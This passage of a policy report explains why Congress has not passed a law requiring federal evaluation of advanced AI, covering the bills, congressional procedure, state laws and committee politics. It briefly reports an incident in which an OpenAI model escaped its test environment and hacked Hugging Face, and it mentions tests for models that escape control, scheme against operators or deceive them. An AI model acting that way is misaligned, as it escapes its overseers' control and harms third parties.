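# Why Congress has not passed a law requiring federal evaluation of advanced AI

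## What an evaluation mandate would require, and where the bills stand

An evaluation mandate is a federal law that would require developers of the most capable AI models to have them tested or audited by the government or by evaluators it recognises. Members of the US Congress have proposed several since 2023, but none had become law as of 5 December 2026. The federal government already examines some models through the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a Commerce Department body that works by voluntary agreement with developers. A mandate would make these examinations compulsory and penalise companies that refused.

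Most of the bills focus on frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time, and on catastrophes more than everyday errors. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (July 2026) counts a risk as catastrophic if a model could foreseeably contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The bill lists three ways this could happen: the model gives someone otherwise unavailable help with a weapon, carries out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escapes the control of its developer or user.

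Lawmakers who want a mandate argue that AI companies now write their own safety rules, leaving the public to rely on "a company's promise," as Rep. Sara Jacobs, a California Democrat, puts it (*Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026). They also cite recent incidents, above all one in which an OpenAI model escaped its test environment and hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models (*Reps. Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill*, Office of Rep. Ted Lieu).

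### Three forms of mandate

In the most demanding form of mandate, the government itself tests the model. Senators Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, proposed this in the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of September 2025. According to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*, the Department of Energy would have 90 days to open a testing programme. Developers would have to hand over code, training data and model weights (the learned numbers that determine how a model behaves) on request. The department's testers would then attack the model as a hostile user might, and look for signs that it could escape control, scheme against its operators or be used as a weapon by a foreign adversary. A developer that released a covered model without complying, even as free open-source software, would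 owe at least $1 million a day.

The Hawley–Blumenthal bill would let a company release its model if it takes part in the testing programme, whatever the tests find. Any standards or licences would come later, from a plan that the Energy Secretary would have to send Congress within 360 days. The programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

The SAFE AI Act, a House draft of December 2026, would go further by placing government evaluators inside AI companies, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). They would test models before the public or even the company's own staff used them. Models would have to meet government standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block one that looked unacceptably dangerous. CAISI could also order a company to keep the growth of its models' capabilities within set limits. Most of this would take effect only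 after 18 months, a delay the paper calls the draft's biggest problem.

Under an independent audit, an outside body checks how the developer manages risk, and the government supervises that body. The most detailed example is the July version of the FRONTIER Act, by Reps. Jay Obernolte (Republican, California) and Lori Trahan (Democrat, Massachusetts). The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan describes two checks. Every large developer would publish a "frontier AI framework", a document setting out how it identifies and limits catastrophic risks, and would hire an auditor each year to check whether it had followed that framework. The very largest developers would also need an independent verification organisation, or IVO, a private body licensed by a new Under Secretary of Commerce. The IVO would make the harder judgement of whether the framework and the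 company's safeguards are good enough.

The bill defines a developer's safeguards as good enough if the model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, taking into account the probability and size of both. Under this cost-benefit test, a model with a considerable chance of doing harm could pass if its expected benefits were large enough. Much would therefore depend on who makes the estimates, and the company being assessed would choose and hire its own verifier. To address this, the bill would require an IVO to prove its independence from the AI industry before getting a licence. The IVO would lose that licence if models it had verified turned out to fall short, unless it had reported the fault and recommended an adequate fix, and the developer had ignored it.

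An IVO that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to refer the matter to the Commerce Secretary, who could suspend the model's development, release or internal use. A provisional order would last 45 days and a final one 90, renewable only on a new finding. Fines for defying an order could reach $10 million per violation per day.

Supporters of private verifiers think a fixed government test would become outdated. Andrew Freedman of Fathom, a group that promotes independent verification, made this case in *What They're Saying*, a set of endorsements from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan. He argued that because AI is hard to measure and changes faster than any law, competing verifiers held accountable for real-world results would work better than rules fixed in statute. Those who prefer government testing reply that oversight should not depend on the industry's goodwill. A coalition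 letter to the Senate, published on 16 September by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026), was compatible with either approach. It called for auditing to be "both mandatory and conducted independently" and for the government, not the companies, to set the standards.

The lightest form of mandate asks developers to test their own systems and report or certify the results. Senators John Thune (Republican, South Dakota) and Amy Klobuchar (Democrat, Minnesota) proposed a bill of this kind in November 2023. It covered AI by its use, in fields such as critical infrastructure and criminal justice, more than by its capability. Companies behind the most sensitive uses would have certified their own compliance with standards written by the Commerce Department. The bill's backers presented it as a "commonsense framework" that would not stifle the country's competitive edge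 (Vote Smart, *Klobuchar, Thune, Commerce Committee Colleagues Introduce Bipartisan AI Bill*). Such a law would be an evaluation mandate only in the loosest sense, because no outsider would routinely check the results. The stricter bills also include self-reporting, as a basis for audits and tests.

None of these forms catches everything. Daniel Ho of Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI has said that testing before release "is important, but it is not enough", according to Biometric Update, and he wants companies to report what goes wrong afterwards too. The FRONTIER and SAFE AI bills include incident reporting, but the Hawley–Blumenthal bill has no standing system for it.

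Both Hawley–Blumenthal and the July FRONTIER Act cover models trained with more than 10^26 operations, or individual arithmetic steps. Regulators can count operations more easily than they can measure danger, but the count is a rough proxy because better methods let developers build more capable models with less computing. A dangerous model could therefore fall below the threshold. Hawley–Blumenthal would let the Energy Secretary propose a new definition, which Congress would have to approve. The FRONTIER Act would let the Under Secretary raise the threshold but not lower it.

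FRONTIER also sets size thresholds, measured over the previous three years. A "large" developer has revenue above $50 million and has spent at least $1 billion on AI development. A "very large" developer, which would need an IVO, has revenue above $5 billion and has spent at least $10 billion. A small company with an unusually dangerous model would have to publish a report on it and disclose serious incidents, but nobody would audit it.

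### The bills

| Bill | Sponsors | Date | Duty on developers | Furthest stage by 5 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Research, Innovation, and Accountability Act | Thune (R), Klobuchar (D) and colleagues | November 2023 | Certify their own compliance with Commerce Department standards for the most sensitive uses | Approval by the Senate Commerce Committee, July 2024; lapsed January 2025 |
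| Secure AI Act | Warner (D), Tillis (R) | May 2024 | No duty to test; a federal database would collect voluntary reports of AI security incidents | Senate committee; lapsed January 2025 |
| Preserving American Dominance in AI Act | Romney (R), Reed (D), Moran (R), King (I), Hassan (D) | December 2024 | Show a new Commerce Department office, before release, that safeguards against weapons and cyber misuse are adequate | Introduction in the Senate; lapsed January 2025 |
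| AI Risk Evaluation Act | Hawley (R), Blumenthal (D) | September 2025 | Submit models to Energy Department testing; no release without taking part | Senate committee |
| Great American AI Act | Obernolte (R), Trahan (D) | June 2026 | Hire a licensed verifier every six months | Discussion draft; reworked into the FRONTIER Act |
| FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) | Obernolte (R), Trahan (D) and four others | July 2026 | Annual audit for large developers; continuing assessment by a licensed verifier for the largest | Referral to two House committees |
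| FRONTIER Act, revised | Trahan (D) | November 2026 | Evaluation by independent verifiers, without binding federal safety standards | Publication by its sponsor |
| SAFE AI Act | Beyer (D), Jacobs (D), Maloy (R) | Outline November 2026, text December 2026 | Government testing before internal or public use | Discussion draft |
| MONITOR Act | Schiff (D) | Week to 4 December 2026 | Federal approval before release, with testing by independent verifiers | Introduction in the Senate |

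The bill that got furthest let companies certify themselves. The three most recent are weeks or days old. Trahan released a summary of her revised bill on 19 November, with the full text to follow, according to Targeted News Service. The SAFE AI Act's sponsors released theirs on 2 December as a discussion draft, which is text published for comment before formal introduction. Sen. Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, argued for his approach in September in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (2026). He praised the idea of independent monitors inside AI companies and wrote that only legislation could require them everywhere.

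Other members have proposed different ways to address the same dangers. Rep. Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Rep. Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, want developers to guarantee that they can shut a model down. Sen. Bernie Sanders, the Vermont independent, proposed a permanent ban on artificial superintelligence and a new Cabinet department to police the industry (Barrett, *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*, 2026). An earlier bill by Sanders and Rep. Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, listed in Steptoe's *Federal Artificial Intelligence Legislative Tracker* (2026), would halt construction of AI data centres until Congress provides for federal review and approval of AI products before release.

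### How a bill becomes law, and who can stop it

Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, one of the people whose praise Trahan's office collected, called the July FRONTIER Act "by far the best AI safety bill ever introduced". He added that passing such a bill "still seems like a pretty heavy lift". Much of the difficulty is procedural.

A new bill goes to the committee that handles its subject. In the House, the Speaker makes the referral and may send one bill to several committees. H.R. 9925 went to two committees on the day it was introduced, Energy and Commerce and Science, Space, and Technology, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) record. Each committee considers the parts within its own field, so more people can delay a broad bill.

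A **markup** is the meeting at which a committee amends a bill and votes on sending it to the full chamber. The chair, who belongs to the majority party, decides whether to hold one. A chair who dislikes a bill can leave it off the agenda, and most bills in Congress end this way, without a vote.

**Floor scheduling.** Committee approval does not guarantee a vote of the full chamber. In the House, the Speaker and the majority leader control the schedule, and the Rules Committee, which answers to the Speaker, sets the terms of debate. Members can bypass them with a discharge petition, but it needs 218 signatures, a majority of the House, so some majority-party members must defy their leaders. In the Senate, the majority leader, who since January 2025 has been Thune, the co-sponsor of the 2023 bill, decides which bills reach the floor.

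Senators can filibuster a bill by extending debate indefinitely, and ending debate takes 60 of the 100 votes. Republicans held 53 seats in the Congress elected in 2024, so even if they were united they needed seven votes from outside the party. Budget bills can pass with a simple majority through a procedure called reconciliation, but its rules limit it to measures that change taxes or spending, so a requirement to test AI models would be hard to pass that way.

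The House and the Senate must pass identical text, so a bill that passes one chamber can still fail in the other without a vote. One example from another area of AI policy is the DEFIANCE Act, which would let victims of sexually explicit deepfakes sue. According to Steptoe's tracker, it passed the Senate in January 2026 and had not received a House vote as of August.

The president may sign the bill or veto it, and Congress can override a veto with a two-thirds vote in each chamber. If the president does neither within ten days, not counting Sundays, the bill becomes law unless Congress has adjourned in a way that prevents its return. In that case the bill dies, which is a risk for any bill passed in the last days of a session.

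Bills that have not become law lapse when a Congress ends, and the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027. Sponsors would then have to reintroduce their bills to new committees. The current bills can therefore pass only in the lame-duck session, the weeks between the November election and the start of the new Congress.

Two shortcuts avoid parts of this route. One is unanimous consent, which lets the Senate pass a bill without a recorded vote. Party leaders first ask every senator's office whether anyone objects, and a single objection prevents the bill from passing this way. The method suits bills that nobody will fight in public, and a mandate with well-funded opponents is unlikely to be one.

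The other shortcut is to attach the measure to a must-pass bill, such as the annual defence bill or the bills that fund the government. Members who would vote against the measure on its own will seldom reject the whole bill over it. But a small group of committee and party leaders settles the final text, and any of them with enough leverage can have an addition removed.

### What the states already require

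While Congress debated, three states wrote their own laws for frontier developers. The contents of these laws matter because federal law can displace state law, which is called preemption. States may be stricter than a federal law that sets a floor, but not one that sets a ceiling.

California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework. It also requires frontier developers generally to issue a report with each new model, report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, and protect whistleblowers. New York's RAISE Act imposes similar duties but shortens the incident-reporting deadline to 72 hours, requires large developers to file ownership details with the state, and raises the maximum penalty to $3 million for repeat violations. Illinois's SB 315 has the same deadline and maximum penalty as New York's law, and also requires independent third-party audits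 of large developers, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*.

Illinois already requires a version of the independent audit that Congress has not required. None of the three state governments tests the models itself. The summary of the July FRONTIER Act lists all three state laws as examples of what its preemption clause was aimed at. Rep. Scott Peters, a California Democrat who co-sponsored the act, defended uniform national standards over fifty separate state ones in *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*, from the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte. By December the position had changed, and Hashim and colleagues found that none of the three newest bills would override stronger state laws.

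### The competing explanations

Seven explanations compete to account for why no mandate has passed:

- Congress is badly organised for AI, with many committees sharing the subject and few chances for a vote.
- Supporters had their best opening in 2023 and 2024 and lost it.
- The White House and Republican leaders oppose a mandate.
- Voluntary testing and executive power have taken the place of a law.
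- The dispute over overriding state laws has held federal standards hostage.
- The AI industry has blocked a mandate with lobbying and campaign money.
- The votes exist, but the leaders who control the floor will not schedule one.

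## The view that Congress is badly organised for AI: many committees, few chances to vote

No permanent committee of Congress has AI as its main subject. An evaluation mandate would regulate companies that sell across state lines, put a federal agency in charge of testing, produce classified findings about weapons and create penalties for the courts to enforce. Different committees handle these matters. On the structural view, several committee chairs can therefore delay a mandate, but none is responsible for getting it passed. Delay can be enough to stop a bill, because unfinished bills lapse when a Congress ends.

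Members of Congress had introduced dozens of AI bills across the two chambers by September 2026, according to *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch* (Bullis, 2026). Senator Chris Van Hollen, a Maryland Democrat running for majority leader, says the Senate "moves like a glacier" while the risks of AI are approaching fast, according to *Chris Van Hollen unveils AI plan* (Giella, 2026).

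### Which committees claim AI

| Chamber | Committee | Basis of its claim |
|---|---|---|
| Senate | Commerce, Science, and Transportation | Interstate commerce, consumer protection, technology and federal technical standards |
| Senate | Judiciary | Courts, legal liability, copyright and civil rights |
| Senate | Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs | How federal agencies buy and use AI |
| Senate | Armed Services | Military AI and cyber defence; writes the Senate's annual defence bill |
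| Senate | Energy and Natural Resources | The Energy Department and its civilian research |
| Senate | Intelligence | Foreign threats and the security of AI companies |
| House | Energy and Commerce | Interstate commerce and consumer protection |
| House | Science, Space, and Technology | Federal research and technical standards |
| House | Judiciary | Courts, legal liability and copyright |

The Senate Commerce Committee has the broadest claim to jurisdiction over AI. It oversees the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the measurement agency that houses CAISI. But its 28 senators and six subcommittees also cover subjects such as fisheries, highways, insurance and weather. When Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, became chairman at the start of the current Congress, he named his priorities in the committee's *Sen. Cruz Designated Chairman of Senate Committee on Commerce, Science,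 and Transportation* as radio spectrum, space exploration, transport and college athletics, "and much more". He did not mention AI there, although he had told an earlier hearing that the committee "should be at the forefront" on the subject, according to remarks on its website.

Other committees have approached AI through their own policy areas. In April 2023 Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat who then chaired the Intelligence Committee, wrote to the heads of AI companies urging them to put security first. He added that some regulation was needed beyond the industry's own commitments, according to Reuters' *US senator urges AI company CEOs to take steps to address risks* (2023). Mike Rounds, a South Dakota Republican, chairs the Armed Services subcommittee on cybersecurity. He and Maria Cantwell of Washington, the senior Democrat on Commerce, asked the White House for a comprehensive approach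 to AI safety and cyber threats, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell, Rounds Urge White House to Build Strong, Coordinated Approach*. Judiciary has held hearings on AI oversight, and the consumer group Public Knowledge used one to propose a new agency for digital companies in its *Letter to Senate Judiciary Committee for AI Oversight Hearing*.

Part of the rivalry is over which agency should test the models, because the committee that oversees that agency would gain influence over the programme. The Energy Department's laboratories already do classified weapons research, while NIST has the standards experts and CAISI's testers. A 2023 bill from Sen. Ben Ray Luján, a New Mexico Democrat, would have used both. Under the bill, NIST would have signed an agreement with the Energy Department to build shared AI testing facilities, some of them classified, according to the Office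 of Senator Luján's *TEST AI Act One Pager* (2023).

Cantwell proposed another division of labour in October 2026. NIST would set standards for frontier models, the government and outside groups would test the models continuously, and independent auditors would confirm that developers complied. In Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026), a committee aide said that testing whether a model can help design a nuclear or biological weapon might take national security expertise, while outside testers might know more about whether AI agents deceive their operators. A bill like this would give the committees for commerce, energy, defence and intelligence a reason to seek a role in it.

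### What happened to the Hawley–Blumenthal bill

The AI Risk Evaluation Act shows how the committee system can give a bill to someone who wants a different law. The bill would put testing in the Energy Department, but the Senate sent it to the Commerce Committee on 29 September 2025 (U.S. Senate, *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, 2025). The Senate normally gives a bill to the one committee that handles its main subject. It probably chose Commerce because the bill's limits on release apply to models "for use in interstate or foreign commerce".

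Neither sponsor is listed as a member of the Senate Commerce Committee, so they could not offer amendments at a markup or vote on sending their own bill to the floor. The Judiciary Committee, to which both belong, had heard most of their case in a series of AI hearings they led in 2023, but it never received the bill.

The bill's sponsors wanted a new rule, but Cruz, the chairman they had to persuade, had announced a plan to relax rules less than three weeks before he received their bill. On 10 September 2025 he proposed a "light-touch" approach to AI, according to Bloomberg Government's *Key GOP Senator Opens AI Regulation Debate Urging a Light Touch* (2025). His own bill would create a regulatory sandbox, in which AI companies could apply for temporary waivers from regulation while they experimented. The technology industry supported it, but Roll Call's *AI rush prompts raft of guardrail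 proposals* (2025) found it unclear whether he could win over people worried about harm from AI.

In March 2026 Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican who chairs one of the committee's subcommittees, signed on as a cosponsor. According to the blog post *New Cosponsor Added for S 2938* (Chemical Facility Security News, 2026), she might have enough influence to get the bill considered, but opposition from the AI industry could still stop it. No markup followed, and LegisLetter's tracking page, *S. 2938*, lists the September 2025 referral as the latest action. Almost a year after that referral, Hawley and Blumenthal were pressing congressional leaders for a vote (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*).

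The episode is good evidence of a chair's power but weaker evidence that Congress has too many committees, because only one committee ever had the bill. If the Senate had sent it to Judiciary, the sponsors could have argued for it as members. Cruz also sits on Judiciary, but he does not chair it.

### Obernolte, Guthrie and the House leadership

In the House, the FRONTIER Act started with an advantage that the Hawley–Blumenthal bill lacked, because Obernolte and Trahan both sit on Energy and Commerce, one of the two committees that received the FRONTIER Act. Obernolte also sits on Science. The act still made no progress in either committee.

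House leaders had shown little interest in the proposal even before its sponsors introduced it as a bill. In June 2026, when it was still a discussion draft, reporters asked Majority Leader Steve Scalise, a Louisiana Republican, about AI legislation. He said he would look to Energy and Commerce and its chairman, Brett Guthrie of Kentucky, rather than to Obernolte, according to Roll Call's *Rush to regulate AI divides Democrats in Congress* (2026). This was not unusual, since leaders like to schedule bills that a committee chair is ready to defend, but it left the most detailed bipartisan proposal in the House without the support of the people who would have to advance it.

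Democrats had set up their own panel, the House Commission on AI and the Innovation Economy, under Lieu and two other members. It rejected the draft on the day it came out. Lieu told reporters that the panel spoke only for itself and would have its own framework ready for Hakeem Jeffries, the Democratic leader, by the end of the year. House members were preparing at least two competing plans, while the majority leader waited for a third from Guthrie.

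Even so, the objections Roll Call describes are mostly about what the draft would do. The panel thought it fell short of "the enormity of the moment". The labour federation AFL-CIO, the civil-liberties group ACLU and ARI opposed its three-year override of state AI laws, while Scalise wanted federal law to override state rules he considered bad for innovation. A single AI committee would have had members on both sides of that argument.

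### Proposals for a committee on AI

If the committee system is the problem, one remedy is a committee that deals only with AI. On 29 September 2026, Luján called for a bipartisan Senate select committee, which is a committee the Senate creates for a particular purpose. He argued that Congress needs a dedicated institution to keep pace with the technology (Keith, 2026, *Luján Calls for Bipartisan Senate Select Committee on AI*).

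Sen. Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, made the same request to Thune and to Chuck Schumer, the Senate Democratic leader. He wanted the committee to begin work with the new Congress and to have leaders from both parties, subpoena power and a duty to recommend legislation. He argued in *Gallego Urges Senate Leadership to Establish Bipartisan Senate Select Committee*, published by his office, that Congress could act before experts agree on how likely the dangers are or when they will arrive.

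After Democrats won both chambers in November, the idea of a select committee on AI became part of the contest between Schumer and Van Hollen to lead the new Senate majority. John Hickenlooper, a Colorado Democrat, wrote to both men on 19 November that the Senate was acting "too slowly". His letter suggested a select committee that would complement the existing ones and give AI constant attention (Office of Senator Hickenlooper, 2026). Senate Democrats were by then debating how to set up guardrails quickly in the next Congress, according to the Associated Press' *Senator proposes select committee on AI as Democrats hope to move quickly* (2026).

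Van Hollen answered Hickenlooper by proposing a joint committee of both chambers, reasoning that AI touches every standing committee in the Senate. He also wants to bring back the Office of Technology Assessment, a staff of technical advisers that Congress stopped funding in 1995. Schumer's spokesperson told Giella that the senator had been working for months with the incoming Democratic committee chairs so that they could start on an AI agenda in January.

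Schumer had already tried working through the existing committees. In 2023 he expected each committee to contribute on the parts of AI within its field, and predicted a package within "months", according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Threat Unites Bipartisan Senate Group Helmed by Schumer*. KPBS's *A bipartisan group of senators unveils a plan to tackle artificial intelligence* (2024) described the plan his working group published that May as a set of actions for committees to take. The group had no authority over the committee chairs, so it could only make requests. The Senate AI Working Group's *AI Roadmap* says committees "should reflect" on how AI relates to other technologies, and that the senators "hope" committees will seek outside advice. Supporters of a new committee can fairly cite this attempt as a reason to try something else.

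Whether a new committee would help depends on its powers. Hickenlooper's would complement the existing committees, and Gallego's would make recommendations. Neither senator proposed taking AI bills away from Commerce, so a bill requiring evaluation could go through an extra round of hearings and then go to the same Commerce chair. The House has already had a similar body, a bipartisan AI task force chaired by Obernolte and co-chaired by Lieu. It published a long report in December 2024 but had no power to send a bill to the floor.

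Sen. Elissa Slotkin, a Michigan Democrat, wants a more powerful body, a joint committee modeled on the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, according to Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* (2026). Congress created the atomic energy committee in 1946 and let it send bills to both chambers, which joint committees normally cannot do. The committee also came to promote the nuclear industry it oversaw, and Congress abolished it in 1977. An AI committee with the same authority could advance an evaluation mandate faster if its chair supported one, but a chair who opposed it could block it more completely than Cruz can today.

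Creating such a committee would take time. Senators can filibuster the resolution that sets up a select committee, and a joint committee needs the agreement of the House. The chairs of existing committees would also have to accept a rival committee, although some of their members seem ready to, including Luján and Hickenlooper, who both sit on Commerce.

### How much the committee system explains

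Since the mid-1970s, the House has allowed bills to go to more than one committee. Roger Davidson, Walter Oleszek and Thomas Kephart, in *One Bill, Many Committees* (1988), found that these bills were less likely to succeed than bills sent to a single committee. That fits the structural view, but the comparison doesn't show how much of the difference the committees caused, because bills sent to several committees also tend to be broad, and a broad bill gives more people something to oppose.

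David King's *Turf Wars* (1997) helps explain why so many committees have a claim on AI. King argued that committees acquire new subjects largely through the referral of individual bills, because each referral sets a precedent for later ones. Ambitious members therefore write bills that will be referred to their own committee. As a result, many committees will claim a new and prominent subject, whether or not Congress is close to passing a law about it.

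House leaders can also limit the delay. Since 1995 the Speaker has had to name a primary committee for most bills that go to several committees, and the Speaker can give the others a deadline. A Speaker who wanted a vote on the FRONTIER Act could set a deadline to keep the second committee from holding it up.

Several AI bills got through committee in 2024, which the structural view does not easily explain. SIIA's *11 Group Letter to Congressional Leadership on AI Bills* (2024), sent in November, lists some of them. The CREATE AI Act, which would have given researchers computing power to study new models, had passed committees in both chambers. Senate Commerce and House Science had each approved a bill to secure long-term support for NIST's work on AI. Like the Thune–Klobuchar bill, these bills lapsed in January 2025, so the obstacle came after the committee stage. However, the bills in the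 letter mostly funded research or organised the government's own work, which made them easier to support than a mandate. A bill requiring testing might have met more resistance in the same committees.

Events inside Senate Commerce in 2026 count more heavily against the structural view. Cruz was negotiating an AI safety bill with Klobuchar, who also sits on the committee. *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reports that the talks were at a standstill by 29 September. Cruz said he wanted to go ahead but that "we don't yet have bipartisan agreement on that bill". He added that any markup would have to wait for the lame-duck session and that he was "frustrated by that".

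Thune, another member of Commerce, said he was also working on an AI bill. Cantwell had no part in those negotiations, and on 7 October she published her own framework, with federal standards and possible civil or criminal penalties. Roll Call reported that Cruz wanted a role for "independent judges" of AI safety and a federal standard that would deal with the "patchwork of state laws". These four senators could have agreed on a text without another committee's permission, but they wanted different laws. The way Congress is organised made their disagreement more damaging, because it left only the lame-duck session for a markup.

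Congress has also passed broad technology laws through much the same committees. The CHIPS and Science Act of 2022, which subsidised semiconductor factories and authorised more spending on research, grew out of a Senate package with sections from the Commerce, Foreign Relations, Homeland Security and other committees. Schumer, then majority leader, co-wrote an early version and assembled the package. The Senate passed it in June 2021, and the House passed a rival version in February 2022. More than a hundred members tried and failed to reconcile the two, so leaders brought a smaller bill to the floor. It became law that August.

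Divisions between committees and chambers delayed the CHIPS and Science Act by more than a year and led Congress to drop many of its original provisions. The act survived because the majority leader kept pushing it and because it included about $52 billion for the chip industry, which gave companies and their local members of Congress a reason to support it. An evaluation mandate would impose new duties on AI developers and bring money to few districts, so it would depend even more on a leader willing to keep pushing it.

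## The view that the chance was lost in 2023 and 2024

Chuck Schumer, the New York Democrat who was Senate majority leader in 2023 and 2024, wanted an AI law and made AI one of his main projects. OpenAI had released ChatGPT weeks before the 118th Congress opened in January 2023. The heads of AI companies were asking for rules, and some prominent Republicans wanted them too. People who think supporters of a law lost their chance in these years argue that conditions were never as good again. They say supporters spent the time on consultation until Democrats lost the Senate in the November 2024 election.

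### From the first hearing to the Senate roadmap

Congress heard the case for a mandate as early as 16 May 2023, when Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told a Senate Judiciary subcommittee that he would create an agency to license models above a certain level of capability. He also wanted tests for dangerous abilities and independent audits. Christina Montgomery of IBM disagreed, and asked Congress to regulate particular uses of AI instead of the technology itself. Lawmakers were still divided between these two approaches when they began writing bills.

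Richard Blumenthal, who chaired the subcommittee, and Josh Hawley, its senior Republican, published a licensing framework on 8 September 2023. It would have required developers of sophisticated general-purpose models to register with an independent oversight body, which could have audited them, and to test their models before release as a condition of holding a licence. Blumenthal called the framework "the first tough, comprehensive legislative blueprint" and hoped to have a detailed proposal by the end of the year, according to Inside Privacy's *Senators Release Bipartisan Framework for AI Legislation* (2023). CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, noted that the government would need to settle some definitions before it could license AI firms properly. The two senators did not introduce a licensing bill in that Congress. They introduced their AI Risk Evaluation Act two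 years after publishing the framework.

Schumer had meanwhile started a separate process with Mike Rounds, Martin Heinrich (Democrat, New Mexico) and Todd Young (Republican, Indiana). After three briefings for senators, the four held nine closed meetings with more than 150 experts in the autumn of 2023, called AI Insight Forums. Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg, Altman and the heads of the AFL-CIO and the Writers Guild attended the first. Schumer said afterwards that every guest had raised a hand when he asked whether government should play a role in regulating AI. Hawley stayed away, objecting that the Senate was taking advice from the companies it ought to regulate.

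The four senators published their roadmap on 15 May 2024. Schumer told the Senate that Congress had faced a choice between watching "from the sidelines" and trying to regulate AI before it was too late, according to Senate Democrats' *Majority Leader Schumer Floor Remarks On The Release Of The Roadmap*. The roadmap's most definite figure was for spending of at least $32 billion a year on AI innovation outside defence.

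The Senate AI Working Group encouraged companies to test their models in detail and to hold back any that could not meet industry standards, but it did not propose making either step compulsory. After a year of work, its four senators left the main question, "what circumstances would warrant a requirement of pre-deployment evaluation", to committees. The group preferred rules based on what a model can do, and suggested that committees look for stand-in measures where tests could not yet measure those capabilities directly.

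Four other senators had already proposed a plan for federal oversight of frontier models. Mitt Romney (Republican, Utah), Jack Reed (Democrat, Rhode Island), Jerry Moran (Republican, Kansas) and Angus King (independent, Maine) sent it to the working group's leaders in April 2024. It covered biological, chemical, nuclear and cyber threats, according to *Romney, Reed, Moran, King Unveil Framework to Mitigate Extreme AI Risks*, from Reed's office. The roadmap did not recommend the plan.

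Outside groups criticized the roadmap more harshly than the senators' colleagues did. Miller and Hendrix (2024), in *US Senate AI Report Meets Mostly Disappointment, Condemnation*, collected responses from civil society, almost all of them negative. Amba Kak and Sarah Myers West, who run the AI Now Institute, said the forums had "functioned as a stalling tactic". Spencer Overton, a law professor, counted three uses of the word "bias", two of them in the appendix. Others complained that the senators had ignored the market power of the largest companies and the work the Biden administration had already done. Frazier (2024), in *The Road to Regulating AI*, noted criticism of the roadmap's lack of detail and its focus on innovation.

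These critics wanted different laws, and few wanted the one Romney's group had in mind. AI Now wanted companies to show that their products were safe before releasing them. The Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law wanted testing for bias and other harms before and after release. The ACLU's main concern was discrimination in housing, hiring and public benefits. These groups would have had little reason to lobby for a bill that required testing only for weapons and cyber risks, and most Republicans would have opposed one that required testing for discrimination.

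### The July 2024 markup

The roadmap's bills then went to the Senate Commerce Committee, where Maria Cantwell was chair and Ted Cruz was the senior Republican. The committee had already pulled some of them from a markup planned for May, according to DLA Piper's *Major AI legislation advances in Senate* (2024). They also competed with a data-privacy bill for the committee's time. In mid-July Cantwell still hoped to take up both subjects by the end of the month, according to Axios' *Senate Commerce tries to boost AI and privacy before August recess* (2024). The privacy bill was not on the final agenda.

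The Senate Commerce Committee approved ten AI bills on 31 July 2024, nearly all by voice vote (*Executive Session*, 2024). Five of them dealt with testing or research on advanced AI.

| Bill | Lead sponsors | Main provisions | Testing duty on companies | Committee vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Future of AI Innovation Act | Cantwell (D), Young (R) | A legal basis for the AI Safety Institute, voluntary standards, testbeds at national laboratories | None | Voice vote |
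| VET AI Act | Hickenlooper (D), Capito (R) | Federal guidelines for outside evaluators | None | Voice vote |
| TEST AI Act | Luján (D) | Shared government testing facilities | None | Voice vote |
| CREATE AI Act | Heinrich (D), Young (R) | Computing power for researchers | None | 19–7 |
| AI Research, Innovation, and Accountability Act | Thune (R), Klobuchar (D) | Reports, risk assessments and certification for sensitive uses | Certification against federal testing standards | Voice vote |

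The AI Safety Institute became CAISI in 2025. The Biden administration had set up the institute without a statute, so a later administration could close it or change its purpose.

Only the Thune–Klobuchar bill would have obliged AI companies to meet a testing standard. Under the committee's version, printed that December (U.S. Senate, 2024), a violation could have cost $300,000 or twice the value of the system, whichever was greater. The Commerce Secretary could have banned a system if its owner broke the rules on purpose. The committee also strengthened the enforcement section by giving the Secretary explicit power to investigate. But the bill applied only to particular uses of AI, so a developer could have released a chatbot able to help design a weapon without certifying anything. *Thune Applauds Passage of Bipartisan AI Bill in Senate Commerce Committee* (Office of Senator John Thune,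 2024) described the aim as "basic rules of the road" that would also limit government intervention.

Cruz had filed dozens of amendments. The most sweeping would have replaced the Future of AI Innovation Act with a ten-year moratorium on the AI rules in Biden's 2023 executive order and similar documents. It would also have required Congress to approve every major AI rule from the Commerce Department, according to Axios' *Senate Commerce leaders splinter on AI* (2024). No other senator supported it.

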